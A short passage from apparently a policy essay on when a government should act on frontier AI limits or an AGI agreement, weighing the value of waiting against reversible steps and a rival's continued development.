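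Waiting has option value only if the government learns something in the meantime. If the limits on frontier AI hold, it might learn nothing in three months while its researchers move to other work. While it waits, it should take reversible steps, such as building a data centre that its hospitals could use anyway, recalling former specialists and demanding wider inspections.

The same reasoning applies before signing. Evidence about AGI arrives much faster while companies are still training larger models, so a doubting state that waited a year to decide might learn a great deal. But its rival would also be developing AI during that year, and might no longer offer the same terms afterwards.
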